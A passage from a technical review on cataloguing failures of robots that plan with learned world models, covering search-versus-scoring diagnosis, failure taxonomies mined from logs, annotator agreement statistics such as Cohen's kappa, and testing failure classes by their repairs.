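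A team working with a real arm has no perfect simulator to substitute for the learned model, but it can restore the scene, execute some of the planner's candidates, and apply the scoring rule to the recorded camera images. This scores those candidates without using the model's predictions, but it doesn't show which other candidates a search with better predictions would have found.

### Finding the cause of a single failure

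Success rates assign blame on average, whereas a catalogue has to classify individual failures. Jia and colleagues do this with tasks whose solution they already know. Let c be the score computed from predictions, where lower is better. A failure is a search failure if

c(known solution) < lowest c among the candidates tried

To find out whether the search or the scoring rule caused a planning failure, one can compare the score of a known solution with that of the best candidate recorded during the search. If the known solution scores better, the failure is a search failure, because the scoring rule would have chosen that solution if the search had proposed it. Otherwise, it is a scoring failure. In one PushT case, the known solution scored 0.091 and the best recorded candidate 0.33 (lower is better), so the search was at fault.

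| Task and model | Search failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 29 | 34 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 23 | 28 |
| Wall (navigation through a door), DINO-WM | 19 | 25 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 0 | 67 |

This is consistent with the larger search helping on PushT but not on Metaworld with the same model. The "search failure" label depends on which solution and candidates are compared, so it doesn't guarantee that a larger search would succeed.

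"Scoring failure" can also be a misleading name, because the score depends on the model's predictions. Jia and colleagues applied the same distance formula to images of the states that the simulated Metaworld robot actually reached. It then ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time, compared with 54% when it used predictions. The formula was therefore sound for these plans, and the problem was the model's predictions. A catalogue should have separate classes for a sound rule applied to bad predictions and a rule that ranks real outcomes wrongly.

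Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, made the same comparison on the final candidates of a small search. Their score is 0 when the rule always picks the best candidate and 1 when it does no better than a random pick. In PointMaze, a maze task, replacing JEPA-WM's predictions with real outcomes lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.06, so the model caused most of the bad choices. On PushT, the score fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so the distance formula itself separated those candidates poorly. The formula may still distinguish a complete solution, as it did in the known-solution test, but fail to rank near misses.

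### When components interact

Swapping one component at a time works only if each repair has roughly the same effect whatever the other components are. Suppose a model predicts that missed grasps succeed, and the scoring rule also ignores whether the gripper holds the cup. The success rates might be:

| | Original scoring rule | Better scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned model** | 40% | 45% |
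| **True simulator** | 45% | 90% |

Replacing either the model or the scoring rule alone gains 5 points, so each seems to contribute little to the failures, yet replacing both gains 50. Replacing them one after the other doesn't solve the problem, because whichever is replaced second gets credit for 45 points. Averaging over both orders gives each component 25 points, but this hides the most useful fact, that neither replacement helps much alone.

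Singh found that the effect of the scoring rule depended on the model. The table gives success over 50 episodes for two versions of LeWorldModel, a reproduction and the original release.

| Scoring rule | Reproduction | Original release |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned estimate of remaining steps | 98% | 34% |

The rule that works best with the reproduction does much worse than decoded positions with the original. Singh attributes this to the original model's larger prediction errors, which produce states unlike those the learned estimate was trained on. The 34% comes from an improved version that was also trained on predicted states. Only one copy of each model was trained, so the cause isn't certain, but the reversal is large. An engineer who tested the learned rule on one model could not assume it would work well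 with the other.

Replanning can hide the effect of a weak search. In Zhang and Li's PointMaze test with JEPA-WM, a larger search raised the success rate from 61.8% to 77.1% when the robot followed a single plan. With replanning, the same change raised it only from 89.6% to 91.0%.

Search failures and scoring failures are especially hard to separate because the cross-entropy method uses the scores to decide where to sample next. Gao and colleagues blame the search for most failures that remained after their simulator swap. In 86 of 87 failures on Two-Room and 127 of 139 on Cube, the recorded candidates included no sequence that reached the goal. But a bad scoring rule could have steered the search away from such sequences in earlier rounds. In Sommer and Schilling's TwoRoom test, with LeWorldModel and goals 25 steps away, changing only the scoring rule raised the cross-entropy method's success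 rate from 84% to 100%. A lack of good candidates is therefore weak evidence that the search is at fault. Scoring a known solution for each failed episode would be a better test.

Changing the model can also change the failure label. Jia and colleagues kept the PushT tasks and planner the same but stored DINO-WM's predictor at lower numerical precision. On 32 development tasks, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. The label "search failure" therefore fit PushT only with the more accurate, full-precision model.

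With three components and two versions of each, testing every combination takes eight sets of runs. If that is too many, a team can test the pairs most likely to interact, starting with the model and the scoring rule. When two repairs work only together, the catalogue should record a joint cause.

### How rarely benchmarks execute predictions

Few standard benchmarks make such experiments easy. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, classified 160 benchmarks for robots, embodied agents and world models:

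| What the benchmark scores | Number |
|---|---|
| Task success of a policy run in an environment | 113 |
| Quality of predictions or generated video, with nothing executed | 43 |
| Task success after turning predictions into executed actions | 4 |

The last four, RoboWM-Bench, World-in-World, WorldArena and WorldSimBench, make up 2.5% of the total. Most benchmarks for world models therefore can't show whether a prediction error would change what a robot does.

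The figure understates how often researchers test planners, because it counts benchmarks, not experiments. Many of the 113 benchmarks accept any controller, and several of the studies above ran world-model planners on one of them, Metaworld. The survey also lists 11 benchmarks that explicitly compare world-model policies with direct ones. That count may be too high, because it includes CoPhy, a 2019 benchmark that the survey classes as open loop.

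Even a benchmark that executes the plans reports mainly whether the task succeeded, which does not explain why a plan failed. To help identify the cause, the benchmark would also have to save the planner's candidate plans with their predicted scores and execute a sample of the rejected ones.

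## Failure classes extracted from robot logs

With logs, a team can collect recorded failures first and then find out which ones recur, whereas the experiments described so far started from a failure that researchers already suspected. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, provided the robot recorded them.

### From a video to a class

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automate the sorting. They start with a set of recordings, each with a known time of failure. For a robot that drops a pot, the method works like this:

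1. **Select frames.** Starting at the moment of failure, a program moves backwards and forwards through the video. It keeps a frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept, so long stretches without change add few images.
2. **State a reason.** A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes the scene and the robot's actions, then gives a plausible cause, such as the pot slipping while the robot carried it.
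3. **Group the reasons.** A language model, o4-mini, sorts the written reasons into groups and gives each a name, a description and keywords. It does this several times with differently worded instructions, then merges the results into one list. Nobody sets the number of groups in advance.
4. **Assign the cases.** The language model matches each reason to the most suitable classes and marks any that fit nowhere as outliers for later review.

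The grouping uses only the written reasons, so two drops in very different kitchens can end up in the same class. But if the reason in step 2 is wrong, the later steps cannot correct it.

### The test against eight expert classes

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on RoboFail, a dataset that Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) introduced in *REFLECT*. It has 100 simulated failures, ten for each of ten kitchen tasks, and 30 failures of a real UR5e arm in a toy kitchen. Experts defined eight failure classes for it, so researchers can use it to test whether a method recovers known classes. But the dataset's makers inserted the simulated failures by hand, and a person steered the real arm to imitate a failing robot, so the class frequencies reflect what the makers chose to include.

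| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, simulated videos | Share matching the expert's reason | 76% |
| Reasons, real arm | Share matching the expert's reason | 57% |
| Discovered classes | Precision | 0.92 |
| Discovered classes | Coverage | 1.00 |
| Assignment of cases | F1, which combines precision and recall | 85.5% |

A language model judged whether the reasons matched. For precision and coverage, a language model also rated the similarity Sᵢⱼ between each discovered class i and each expert class j, from 0 to 1. With L discovered classes,

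precision = (1/L) Σᵢ maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ

coverage = (1/8) Σⱼ maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ

Precision is high if every discovered class resembles some expert class, and coverage is high if every expert class has a discovered counterpart. The harmonic mean of the two was 0.958 with the merging in step 3. BERTopic, an existing text-grouping method, scored 0.875 when a language model summarised its groups. Without merging, single runs averaged 0.849, so the advantage over BERTopic depends on merging.

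The formulas don't penalise vagueness, so the result depends on the grader giving vague classes low ratings. If the grader rated "the robot made a mistake" as fully similar to all eight expert classes, that one class would score 1.00 on both measures.

The method found counterparts for all eight classes even though the judge rejected about a quarter of the reasons given for simulated failures. A class can emerge from a few correctly explained cases, but the class frequencies are less reliable because every wrong reason can move a case to another class. On the real arm, 13 of the 30 reasons did not match the expert's. The method also used information that a robot in service may not provide, including the time of each failure and the robot's action plan.

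The available sensors also limit which classes can emerge. For example, a microphone can pick up a pot hitting the floor when the camera is pointing elsewhere. Liu and colleagues built a system that explains failures using sound as well as images. On the real arm, removing the sound lowered its share of correct explanations for execution failures from 69% to 50%.

### Car crashes and office collisions

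Gupta and colleagues also applied the method to 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses. The resulting classes include rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections and unsafe lane changes. They resemble a US Department of Transportation list of pre-crash situations, but the comparison has no numerical score.

The other case study used collisions of a simulated robot driving through offices. Its classes include thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged narrow gaps, and several match failure types that researchers had previously identified by hand. Gupta and colleagues then collected 40,000 extra training samples in places that fit these classes. Further training on these samples lowered the robot's failure rate from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples spread evenly across the environment lowered it only to 34%.

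This is good evidence that the classes show where the robot needed more data, but weaker evidence that they give the right causes. Extra data near a glass door could help whether the robot had failed to see the glass or had misjudged its distance.

None of the three datasets comes from an autonomous robot in service, despite the paper's title. The dashcam videos show human drivers, and the other failures were planted, imitated or simulated. How well the method works on real deployment logs is still unknown.

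### Mission reports from an underwater robot

Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, used records from 445 dives by Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that surveys the deep sea. A dive usually lasts 12 to 24 hours, and the study covers about 5,400 hours in total. After each dive, Sentry's operators write a paragraph about the goals, what happened and why the dive ended.

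On one dive, a methane sensor attached to Sentry caused uneven drag, and the vehicle wandered off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. It still covered all the planned altitudes. A designer working from a component list might miss this failure, because the sensor and the vehicle can each work properly on their own.

Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, answered fixed questions about each report. They agreed fully on 264 of 387 categorisations (68%), and Thierauf and Scheutz settled the other 123 by hand. If both models made the same mistake, this procedure would not catch it.

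The taxonomy describes each failure in three dimensions:

- **Cause:** hardware, software, the environment or human error.
- **Condition:** a related state, such as "travelling above 0.6 metres per second", and whether the failure came before, during or after it. This dimension also records whether the failure was constant or intermittent, and whether the link to the state is causal or only a correlation.
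- **Effect:** abortive if the mission ends, deviative if the robot departs from the expected behaviour, and degradative if it still behaves normally but may have problems later.

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 253 | 56.9% |
| Deviation, but mission completed | 168 | 37.8% |
| Mission aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

At least one failure event occurred on 43% of dives. A failure event is any departure from the plan, including changes due to bad weather, so this figure is not the rate of robot faults. Hardware was the most common cause, but no cause accounted for a majority. Thierauf and Scheutz give no percentages for individual causes.

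Unlike most collections of failures, the reports also cover dives on which nothing went wrong, so they can be used to calculate a failure rate per mission. 5.4% of missions were aborted, with a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 7.9% if the dives are independent. They may not be, since an unrepaired fault can affect several dives in a row.

The taxonomy can also link failures, since a failure may have several conditions and one of them can be another failure. If poor power regulation knocks out three sensors in turn, each sensor's entry can list the condition "after the power fault", so an engineer knows to repair the power supply first. Distinguishing causation from correlation helps prevent false links. For example, a sensor that always stops in the middle of a dive may seem to fail because of depth, when its settings switch it off after a fixed time.

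However, the coding was simpler than the taxonomy because the models had to choose only one of the four causes. Thierauf and Scheutz also acknowledge that timing and causal links are hard to establish from written reports. The study therefore provides a way to record linked causes but does not estimate how common they are.

### When the records must support a class

Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, also leave logs, called traces. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, which builds a separate list of failure classes for each agent system. A language model first proposes general classes based on common problems with that kind of system and task, and AdaMAST keeps only those with evidence in the traces. Classes for particular roles, such as a solver or a checker, come entirely from the traces.

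In 203 recorded uses of the method, the median list shrank from 24 proposed classes to 20. Some of the removals were duplicates, so the drop doesn't show how many classes lacked evidence. On 117 traces labelled by experts, AdaMAST's classes matched the experts' broad categories better than a handmade list did.

A failure class can appear in the traces without explaining why runs fail. Cemri and colleagues applied one list of failure classes to 85 runs of 17 tasks that the agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed. The median failed run showed signs of four classes, and the median successful run showed three. This overlap would not be visible in a log that contains only failures. Compilers of a catalogue should check how often a class occurs in successful runs before they treat it as a cause of failure.

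AdaMAST's lists for six kinds of task overlapped little, with two lists sharing on average only 14% of their combined classes. When Cemri and colleagues mapped the classes to broad families, such as repeating the same step, the overlap rose to 50%. The broad families may therefore apply to a new system, but the detailed classes have to come from that system's own records.

A robot catalogue keeps its empty classes, so it can use AdaMAST's rule to promote classes but not to delete them. If a robot has never handled glass, its log can't provide evidence for or against a class about transparent objects.

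### What a log leaves out

Most robot datasets contain mainly successful demonstrations, as Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guardian*, partly because collecting failures by running a robot is slow and unsafe. The failures that are recorded are often the obvious ones. Suppose a robot drops 40 cups and puts another 40 slightly out of place. If operators report 90% of the drops but only 20% of the misplacements, the log will contain 36 drops and 8 misplacements, so drops will make up 82% of the recorded failures even though the two problems are equally common.

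Automatic reporting can also miss failures. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) found that wrong placement was the largest class, at 49% of all failures. In 93% of those cases, the robot's program finished without raising an error. A log triggered by error messages would have missed these cases, which made up about 46% of all failures.

Near misses are even easier to overlook. If a gripper passes 1 cm from a glass and then delivers the cup, the run counts as a success and people may never look at it again. The dashcam collection includes near misses, but the office robot's failure set contains only collisions. Sentry's "degradative" category can include problems that have not yet affected a mission, but only if an operator notices them and writes them down.

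Class frequencies also depend on which robots did the most work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 9,834 episodes from a fleet of 96 robots. Some robots succeeded in most of their episodes and others failed in most, so a fleet-wide average might describe none of them well. The log records failed trials separately from system errors, so a software crash is not counted as a missed grasp.

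Even with a complete log, a failure's class depends on the sorting rule. *RoboRSI* (2026) used fixed rules to classify 5,008 failed episodes from simulation, based on recorded events such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. If an episode contains several such events, the last one determines its class. *WorldFailBench* instead uses the earliest event that prevented completion. If an arm drops a cup and then repeatedly fails to pick it up, *RoboRSI* would class the episode as a grasping failure and *WorldFailBench* would class it as a drop. Fixed rules still make the count repeatable, and *RoboRSI* leaves an episode unlabelled when the records don't support any category.

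Causes inferred from video need a separate test, such as fixing the suspected cause and rerunning the failed episodes, as *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) does. After the researchers improved how the robot positions its base, 15 failed episodes succeeded, 11 of which they had already classified as navigation or base-positioning failures. Across four such changes, 29 of the 40 episodes that then succeeded came from the class that the change was meant to address. This supports the classification, although some episodes might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change. Rerunning them with the original system would show how many.

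### Records from planners with world models

No one seems to have published a failure log from a robot in regular service that plans with a learned world model. The closest equivalents are records of test runs, mostly in simulation.

*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) gives the most detailed failure classes. It tracked planners on simulated tasks in which an agent pushes a block to a goal, and classed a failed episode as a stall if the block barely moved during the last third of the episode. In 12 of 15 settings, at least 96% of failures were stalls. In most of these settings, the model kept predicting progress while the block stayed where it was.

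The main planner improves each plan by gradient descent, starting from what is left of the previous plan. In many stalls, the agent moved out and back, so it was in the same situation as before and the planner produced nearly the same plan. With the cross-entropy method, the plans changed and the agent kept moving, but in the three settings reported, the block still stayed in place in 90% to 99% of failures.

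To find the cause, Lee and colleagues scored alternative plans at 101 stalled moments, using both the model's predictions and the simulator's outcomes. With the model's predictions, the scoring rule never selected a simple plan that would have succeeded. Among the stalls where such a plan existed, the same rule selected one in 58% of cases in one setting and 77% in another when it used the simulator's outcomes. Most of the stalls analysed here came from wrong predictions, whereas the robot in the earlier example kept waiting because its scoring rule was faulty, so the same visible behaviour can have different causes.

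Lee and colleagues needed a simulator for this analysis. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) instead sorts failures by comparing the planner's predicted cost before it acts with its predicted cost when it replans from the new image. A real robot could also log both numbers. If the second is more than five times the first, the failure counts as a mismatch. On a simulated cube task, 35 of 52 failures with LeWorldModel were mismatches. The ratio is only a rough warning, because the first number comes from the end of a search and the second from the start of the next one, when the plans are still unrefined. It can also miss errors in the latent state. If the encoder can't distinguish a loose grip from a firm one, the second cost may be as low as the first.

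Researchers can find difficult cases in real-world driving data without waiting for a failure. In *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning*, Nye, Triest and colleagues (2026) tested a learned model on a vehicle driving off-road at more than 10 metres per second. They searched their recordings for groups with similar starting conditions and commands, then ranked the groups by how much the resulting paths differed. For example, the same commands carried the vehicle further on ice than on flat dirt. A team with a robot arm could search for similar grips that sometimes hold and sometimes slip, including slips the arm recovered from.

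Some robots generate a video of the future along with their actions, or turn such a video into actions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to open an oven first. Its generated video showed it picking up the bread instead, and the robot did the same and got stuck at the oven with the bread in its gripper. *EVA* (2026) groups failures from real-robot tests of video models into three categories, including one for robot arms that change shape between frames, but its list of examples doesn't include how often each failure occurred.

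*GreenWAM* (2026) reports that in 19 of 20 randomly chosen failures in familiar scenes, the system correctly predicted what would happen, including the failure. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from errors in perceiving the scene. With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 76% to 99% for the familiar scenes and 43% to 82% for the altered ones. A planner that compared several predicted outcomes might have rejected the actions that led to the 19 correctly predicted failures, if its scoring rule had recognised the failure in each prediction.

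### Using classes from other robots

Logs from other robots can still help identify failures to look for. The table lists four recorded failures, adapted to an arm that plans with a learned world model.

| Recorded failure | Source | What to look for in the planning arm |
|---|---|---|
| An added sensor causes drag | Sentry, real dives | A new cable makes the arm move differently from the prediction |
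| Collision with a thin object | Office robot, simulation | The predicted path passes through a cup handle |
| Object misplaced without an error message | Robot programs | The plan scores well, but the cup is off target |
| Block stays put while the model predicts progress | World-model planner, simulation | The gripper hovers beside the cup and keeps producing similar plans |

All four classes start as hypothesised for the arm, as does any class moved to a new robot. The office robot's collisions don't show whether a world model would predict a clear path through a handle. The stall is the best class to test early because it comes from the same kind of planner as the arm's. Borrowed logs can also miss classes. Sentry's operators plan its survey lines, so its reports are unlikely to reveal model exploitation, however many dives they cover.

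Pacaud and colleagues took failure types partly from earlier taxonomies, including the one in *REFLECT*. To check them, they ran a robot policy on 92 simulated tasks and labelled three failures from each. The borrowed types fitted the new failures, and their overall distribution was similar. But every task contributed three failures, so a task that failed constantly counted no more than one that rarely failed. The check is therefore stronger evidence for the list of classes than for their frequencies.

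For a planning arm, the same check requires records that most robots don't keep. For each run, successful or not, the log must include the chosen plan's predicted rollout and score, the model version, the executed actions and the camera images. Without the predicted rollout, an analyst who finds a dropped cup in the log can't tell whether the model predicted that the grip would hold.

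## Whether annotators assign the same classes

The rate of each failure class depends on who sorts the cases as well as on the sorting rule. To measure the annotators' influence, a team has at least two people label the same cases independently, then measures how often their labels match.

### Cohen's kappa

Some matches happen by chance. Suppose two annotators sort 100 failed grasps into "missed the cup" and "cup slipped". Each uses "missed" 70 times and "slipped" 30 times, and their labels match in 80 cases. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "missed" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "slipped" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would have agreed on 58% anyway. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 42 points that they achieved:

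κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. With 100 cases, the 95% interval for kappa here is about 0.34 to 0.71. With 30 cases, it would be nearly twice as wide.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) points out that both versions require each annotator to choose exactly one class per case.

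Percent agreement can't be converted to kappa without knowing how often each label was used. *WorldFailBench*'s 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84 if annotators had chosen between two equally common labels, but 0.56 if one of the two had covered 90% of cases.

### Rare classes

Many failure classes are rare, which strongly affects kappa. The counts below, each out of 100 cases, come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014). The last column adds the share of all uses of the second label that the other annotator matched.

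| Both chose first label | Labels differ | Both chose second label | Agreement | Kappa | Second label matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 | 86% |
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 | 40% |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0% |

Statisticians call the low values a paradox because the annotators agree on most cases. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic instead, which is 0.895 for the last row. For a failure catalogue, that number would hide the main problem, which is that the annotators each used the rare label five times but never on the same case.

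*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) shows the same pattern in real data, where one comparison of labels for the class "the drift" has 94% agreement but a kappa of 0.32. A catalogue should therefore give the raw counts for each class, since an overall score mostly reflects the common classes. For instance, *MiraBench*'s grader matched human judgments in most cases but missed two thirds of one model's optimistic predictions.

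### Annotators who learned together

Annotators using MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent language-model systems, reached a reported kappa of 0.88. Its developers examined seven such systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. They revised the list through repeated agreement studies and ended with 14 failure modes in three categories.

This procedure makes the definitions clearer, but it also lets annotators learn each other's habits, which the written definitions may not convey. The agreement of 0.88 was among people who took part in the process, so it doesn't measure how well a newcomer would do with the definitions alone.

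In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues derived four classes from MAST and had three new annotators label 536 failed agent runs, after practice on reference examples. Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 for the main class of each failure. For the presence of single classes, it ranged from 0.72 down to 0.37 for "repeated or stalled progress". The study merged and extended some of MAST's classes and used different runs, so it doesn't exactly repeat MAST's test. Still, MAST's 0.88 looks like a poor guide to what another team should expect. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), also on multi-agent systems, four experts reached only 0.398 on one stage of failure.

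Shared hints can raise agreement too. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, three reviewers sorted 30 failed robot episodes into planning, navigation or manipulation, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86. The project's labelling procedure starts with suggestions from an AI system, Codex. If the reviewers had seen the same suggestions, some of their agreement would come from Codex. Kappa was 0.79 for 11 finer classes, with the robot's configuration hidden from the reviewers. Five of those classes had only one or two cases each, too few to judge agreement on each class separately.

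### Overlapping classes and automated graders

The most thorough recent test of a failure class concerns language models solving maths problems. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure "Compositional Collapse", in which a model notices a required part of a problem and then drops or misapplies it. Twelve models solved word problems in eleven languages, and an automated grader, Claude Sonnet 5, checked every solution for evidence of each failure class.

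Of 1,546 failures, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one class. Nearly all of these combined Collapse with "Reasoning Drift", in which the early steps are correct and a later error affects the steps that follow. The two definitions overlap, since a failure can fit both if the model's early steps include a detail that its later steps leave out.

The program gave each failure one label by testing the classes in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. When it tested Collapse first, Collapse was the most common class in all 12 models. When Beesetty tested Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common in 11 of them. Across the six orders that could make a difference, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. The claim that Collapse was the main failure therefore resulted mostly from the order of testing.

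Beesetty then asked native speakers to judge 179 of the solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with the grader on whether the answer was right (kappa 0.932) but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer showed Collapse (0.093). The class could have been too vague for anyone to use, so a second group of native speakers judged the 142 wrong answers again.

| Who judged Collapse | Cases | Agreement | Kappa |
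|---|---|---|---|
| First and second speakers | 121 | 83.5% | 0.659 |
| Second speakers and the grader | 121 | 52.1% | 0.094 |
| The grader and another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 121 | 69.4% | 0.333 |
| Second speakers and the grader, using the speakers' instructions | 106 | 82.1% | 0.636 |

People could apply the class fairly consistently, and so could the same AI model once it had their instructions. The original instructions defined the class more broadly, gave no example, and required the grader to check every solution for every class. Any of these differences could have led it to find Collapse too often. The two AI models also agreed with each other more than either did with people, so a second AI grader is a weak check on the first. However, both groups of speakers saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading.

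A validation result therefore applies only to the grader and instructions that were tested. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) kept MAST's grading instructions and definitions but used a different AI model as the grader, so MAST's original agreement score doesn't show that the new grader is reliable. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI graders can disagree about detailed failure classes even with identical inputs and definitions.

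### What carries over to robots

The choice of tie-break rule can change the class counts in any catalogue that gives overlapping failures one label each. Robot researchers use different rules, as the contrast between *WorldFailBench* and *RoboRSI* showed. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) also labels the earliest causal error, while *RobotAPO* (2026) labels the most severe and visible failure. If an arm grips a cup at a tilt, the cup slips, and the arm then breaks a glass while trying again, the label goes to the tilt under the first rule and probably to the broken glass under the second. Class frequencies from studies that use different rules are therefore not comparable.

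Beesetty's percentages don't apply to robot planning, because they come from eight kinds of school maths problem and a taxonomy made for the study. Classes overlap outside maths too, since the failures that Luan and colleagues studied had an average of 2.77 of the four possible labels, but a robot team has to measure how often classes overlap in its own failures.

Annotators of robot failures also work from different evidence than annotators of text. A written solution shows each step the model wrote down, whereas a robot's gripper may hide the moment a cup starts to slip. But robot logs have timestamps and simulators can record every contact, so a program can settle some questions of the kind that annotators of text have to argue about, such as whether the gripper opened before the cup fell.

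### Remedies and their costs

Allowing several labels per case removes the need for a tie-break. The shares then no longer add up to 100%, and ordinary kappa no longer applies. Moons and Vandervieren solve this by treating each class c as a separate yes-or-no question and pooling the results:

κ = Σ (Po,c − Pe,c) / Σ (1 − Pe,c)

Allowing several labels per case also gives annotators more to disagree about. Luan's three annotators all chose the same main class in 86% of cases, but exactly the same set of labels in only 52%.

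Recording symptom and cause in separate fields shows when annotators agree about what happened but disagree about the cause. Two people may both record "the cup fell from the closed gripper" while one blames the world model and the other the scoring rule. Separate fields take more work per case, and annotators will often leave the cause field empty when the log lacks the predicted rollout.

An indeterminate label keeps annotators from guessing. It can also make agreement look better than it is if annotators use it for all the hard cases and the team then excludes those cases. In Beesetty's second round, the speakers answered "Unclear" for 21 of the 142 cases. Kappa was 0.659 without those cases, 0.650 with all of them counted as "no", and 0.467 with all of them counted as "yes". A catalogue should report such a range and the number of unclear cases.

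Rules written before annotation starts settle predictable disputes between annotators. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, an error doesn't count as the main failure if the robot recovers from it within its next three replanning attempts. Luan and colleagues count repetition as a failure only once the record shows that the current plan can't work, so they allow one justified retry. Such limits are partly arbitrary. Even if every annotator followed the three-attempt rule perfectly, a limit of four might be better.

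The agreement test needs new cases, because definitions revised to settle disputes over one set of videos will fit those videos. Ideally the annotators come from another laboratory and receive only the written guide. This takes longer and usually produces a lower score, but the score is closer to the agreement that readers of the catalogue would reach. Using a single annotator takes the least work. One person made all 756 annotation records for *FailPoint-X* (2026), a collection of robot failures, and the paper notes that agreement therefore can't be estimated.

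### Agreement on a wrong cause

Agreement between annotators measures the reliability of their labels but doesn't establish validity, which is whether the labels are right, because annotators can agree on a wrong cause. For example, two annotators may both blame a weak grip for a dropped cup when the camera had moved and the gripper had closed off-centre. If the video shows only the cup sliding out, more annotators watching the same video will probably make the same mistake.

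Luan and colleagues had a fourth annotator review every case, with the authority to overrule the other three. In 210 cases, the first three had agreed completely on the labels and on the step where the failure began. The reviewer changed 23 of these (11%). The reviewer could also be wrong, so the 11% isn't an error rate, but it does show that three annotators can agree on an annotation that a fourth rejects.

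Sometimes an apparent failure comes from an error in the test. One of Beesetty's problems depends on a family of puppies having spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left the spots out. The models answered the question they received, but the grader compared their answers with the English solution and found Collapse in 27 of 32 cases. The two groups of speakers found it in 4 and 8. Similarly, if a robot benchmark had the wrong target position, the arm would place the cup correctly, the success rule would record a failure, and annotators would look for a cause.

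### Testing a class by its repair

A stronger test is whether a class predicts which repair will work. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* comes close to this test by adding its four repairs one after another and rerunning the same 100 episodes. The table breaks down the results.

| Repair added | Target class | Failures repaired | Of these, in target class | Target class's share of original failures |
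|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example task plans | Planning | 8 | 5 | 21% |
| Memory of earlier images | Planning | 7 | 4 | 21% |
| Moving the base | Navigation | 15 | 11 | 26% |
| Adjusting the gripper's position | Manipulation | 10 | 9 | 53% |

The last column matters because a repair that fixed failures at random would still often fix ones in a common class. The planning and navigation repairs did much better than random. The 9 out of 10 for manipulation is less impressive because manipulation failures were already the majority at the start and made up 47 of the 53 that remained at the end.

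Repairs can also cause new failures or expose later problems. Moving the base caused 4 previously successful episodes to fail. With all four repairs in place, 6 of the 17 original planning failures had become manipulation failures. The planning repair may have worked in those 6 episodes, even though they still count as task failures.

Luan and colleagues also reran failed agent runs unchanged, up to three times each, and 6.9% succeeded. A single intervention guided by the detected symptom repaired 20.15%, while one at a random step without that guidance repaired 3.7%. The two interventions differed in both the step and the advice, so it isn't clear how much the class itself contributed.

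For the cup, suppose the catalogue has two classes. In "false grip", the model predicts that the gripper will hold the cup, but it slips. In "blind score", the model correctly predicts the drop, but the scoring rule still ranks the plan first. The matching repairs are to train the model on failed grips and to make the score require a held cup. The test could run as follows:

1. Collect 60 failed runs that played no part in defining the classes or building the repairs. Have annotators label them from the logs, including the predicted rollouts, until there are 30 in each class.
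2. Recreate each starting scene and run three versions of the robot: unchanged, with the retrained model, and with the new score. Mix up the order, and don't tell the operator the labels.
3. Record whether the task succeeded and whether the original failure came back.
4. Run all three versions on 30 scenes where the robot had succeeded, to see what the repairs break.

Invented results for the 60 failed runs might look like this:

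| Label | Unchanged robot succeeds | Retrained model succeeds | New score succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False grip, 30 runs | 5 | 20 | 7 |
| Blind score, 30 runs | 5 | 8 | 21 |

An engineer who chose the repair by label would get 41 successes out of 60, compared with 28 from using either repair alone on every run. The labels are therefore useful, even though 10 of the runs succeed with no repair. If each repair had succeeded in 20 runs of each class, the labels would not help the engineer choose between the repairs, even if annotators agreed perfectly (a kappa of 1).

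The whole test takes 270 runs, or 13.5 hours of robot time at three minutes per run, including resetting the scene. As with the component swaps, some runs may need both repairs, which would make a correct label look wrong. Adding a fourth version of the robot with both repairs would identify those runs, but it would require another 90 runs.

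## Why a catalogue cannot show that it is complete

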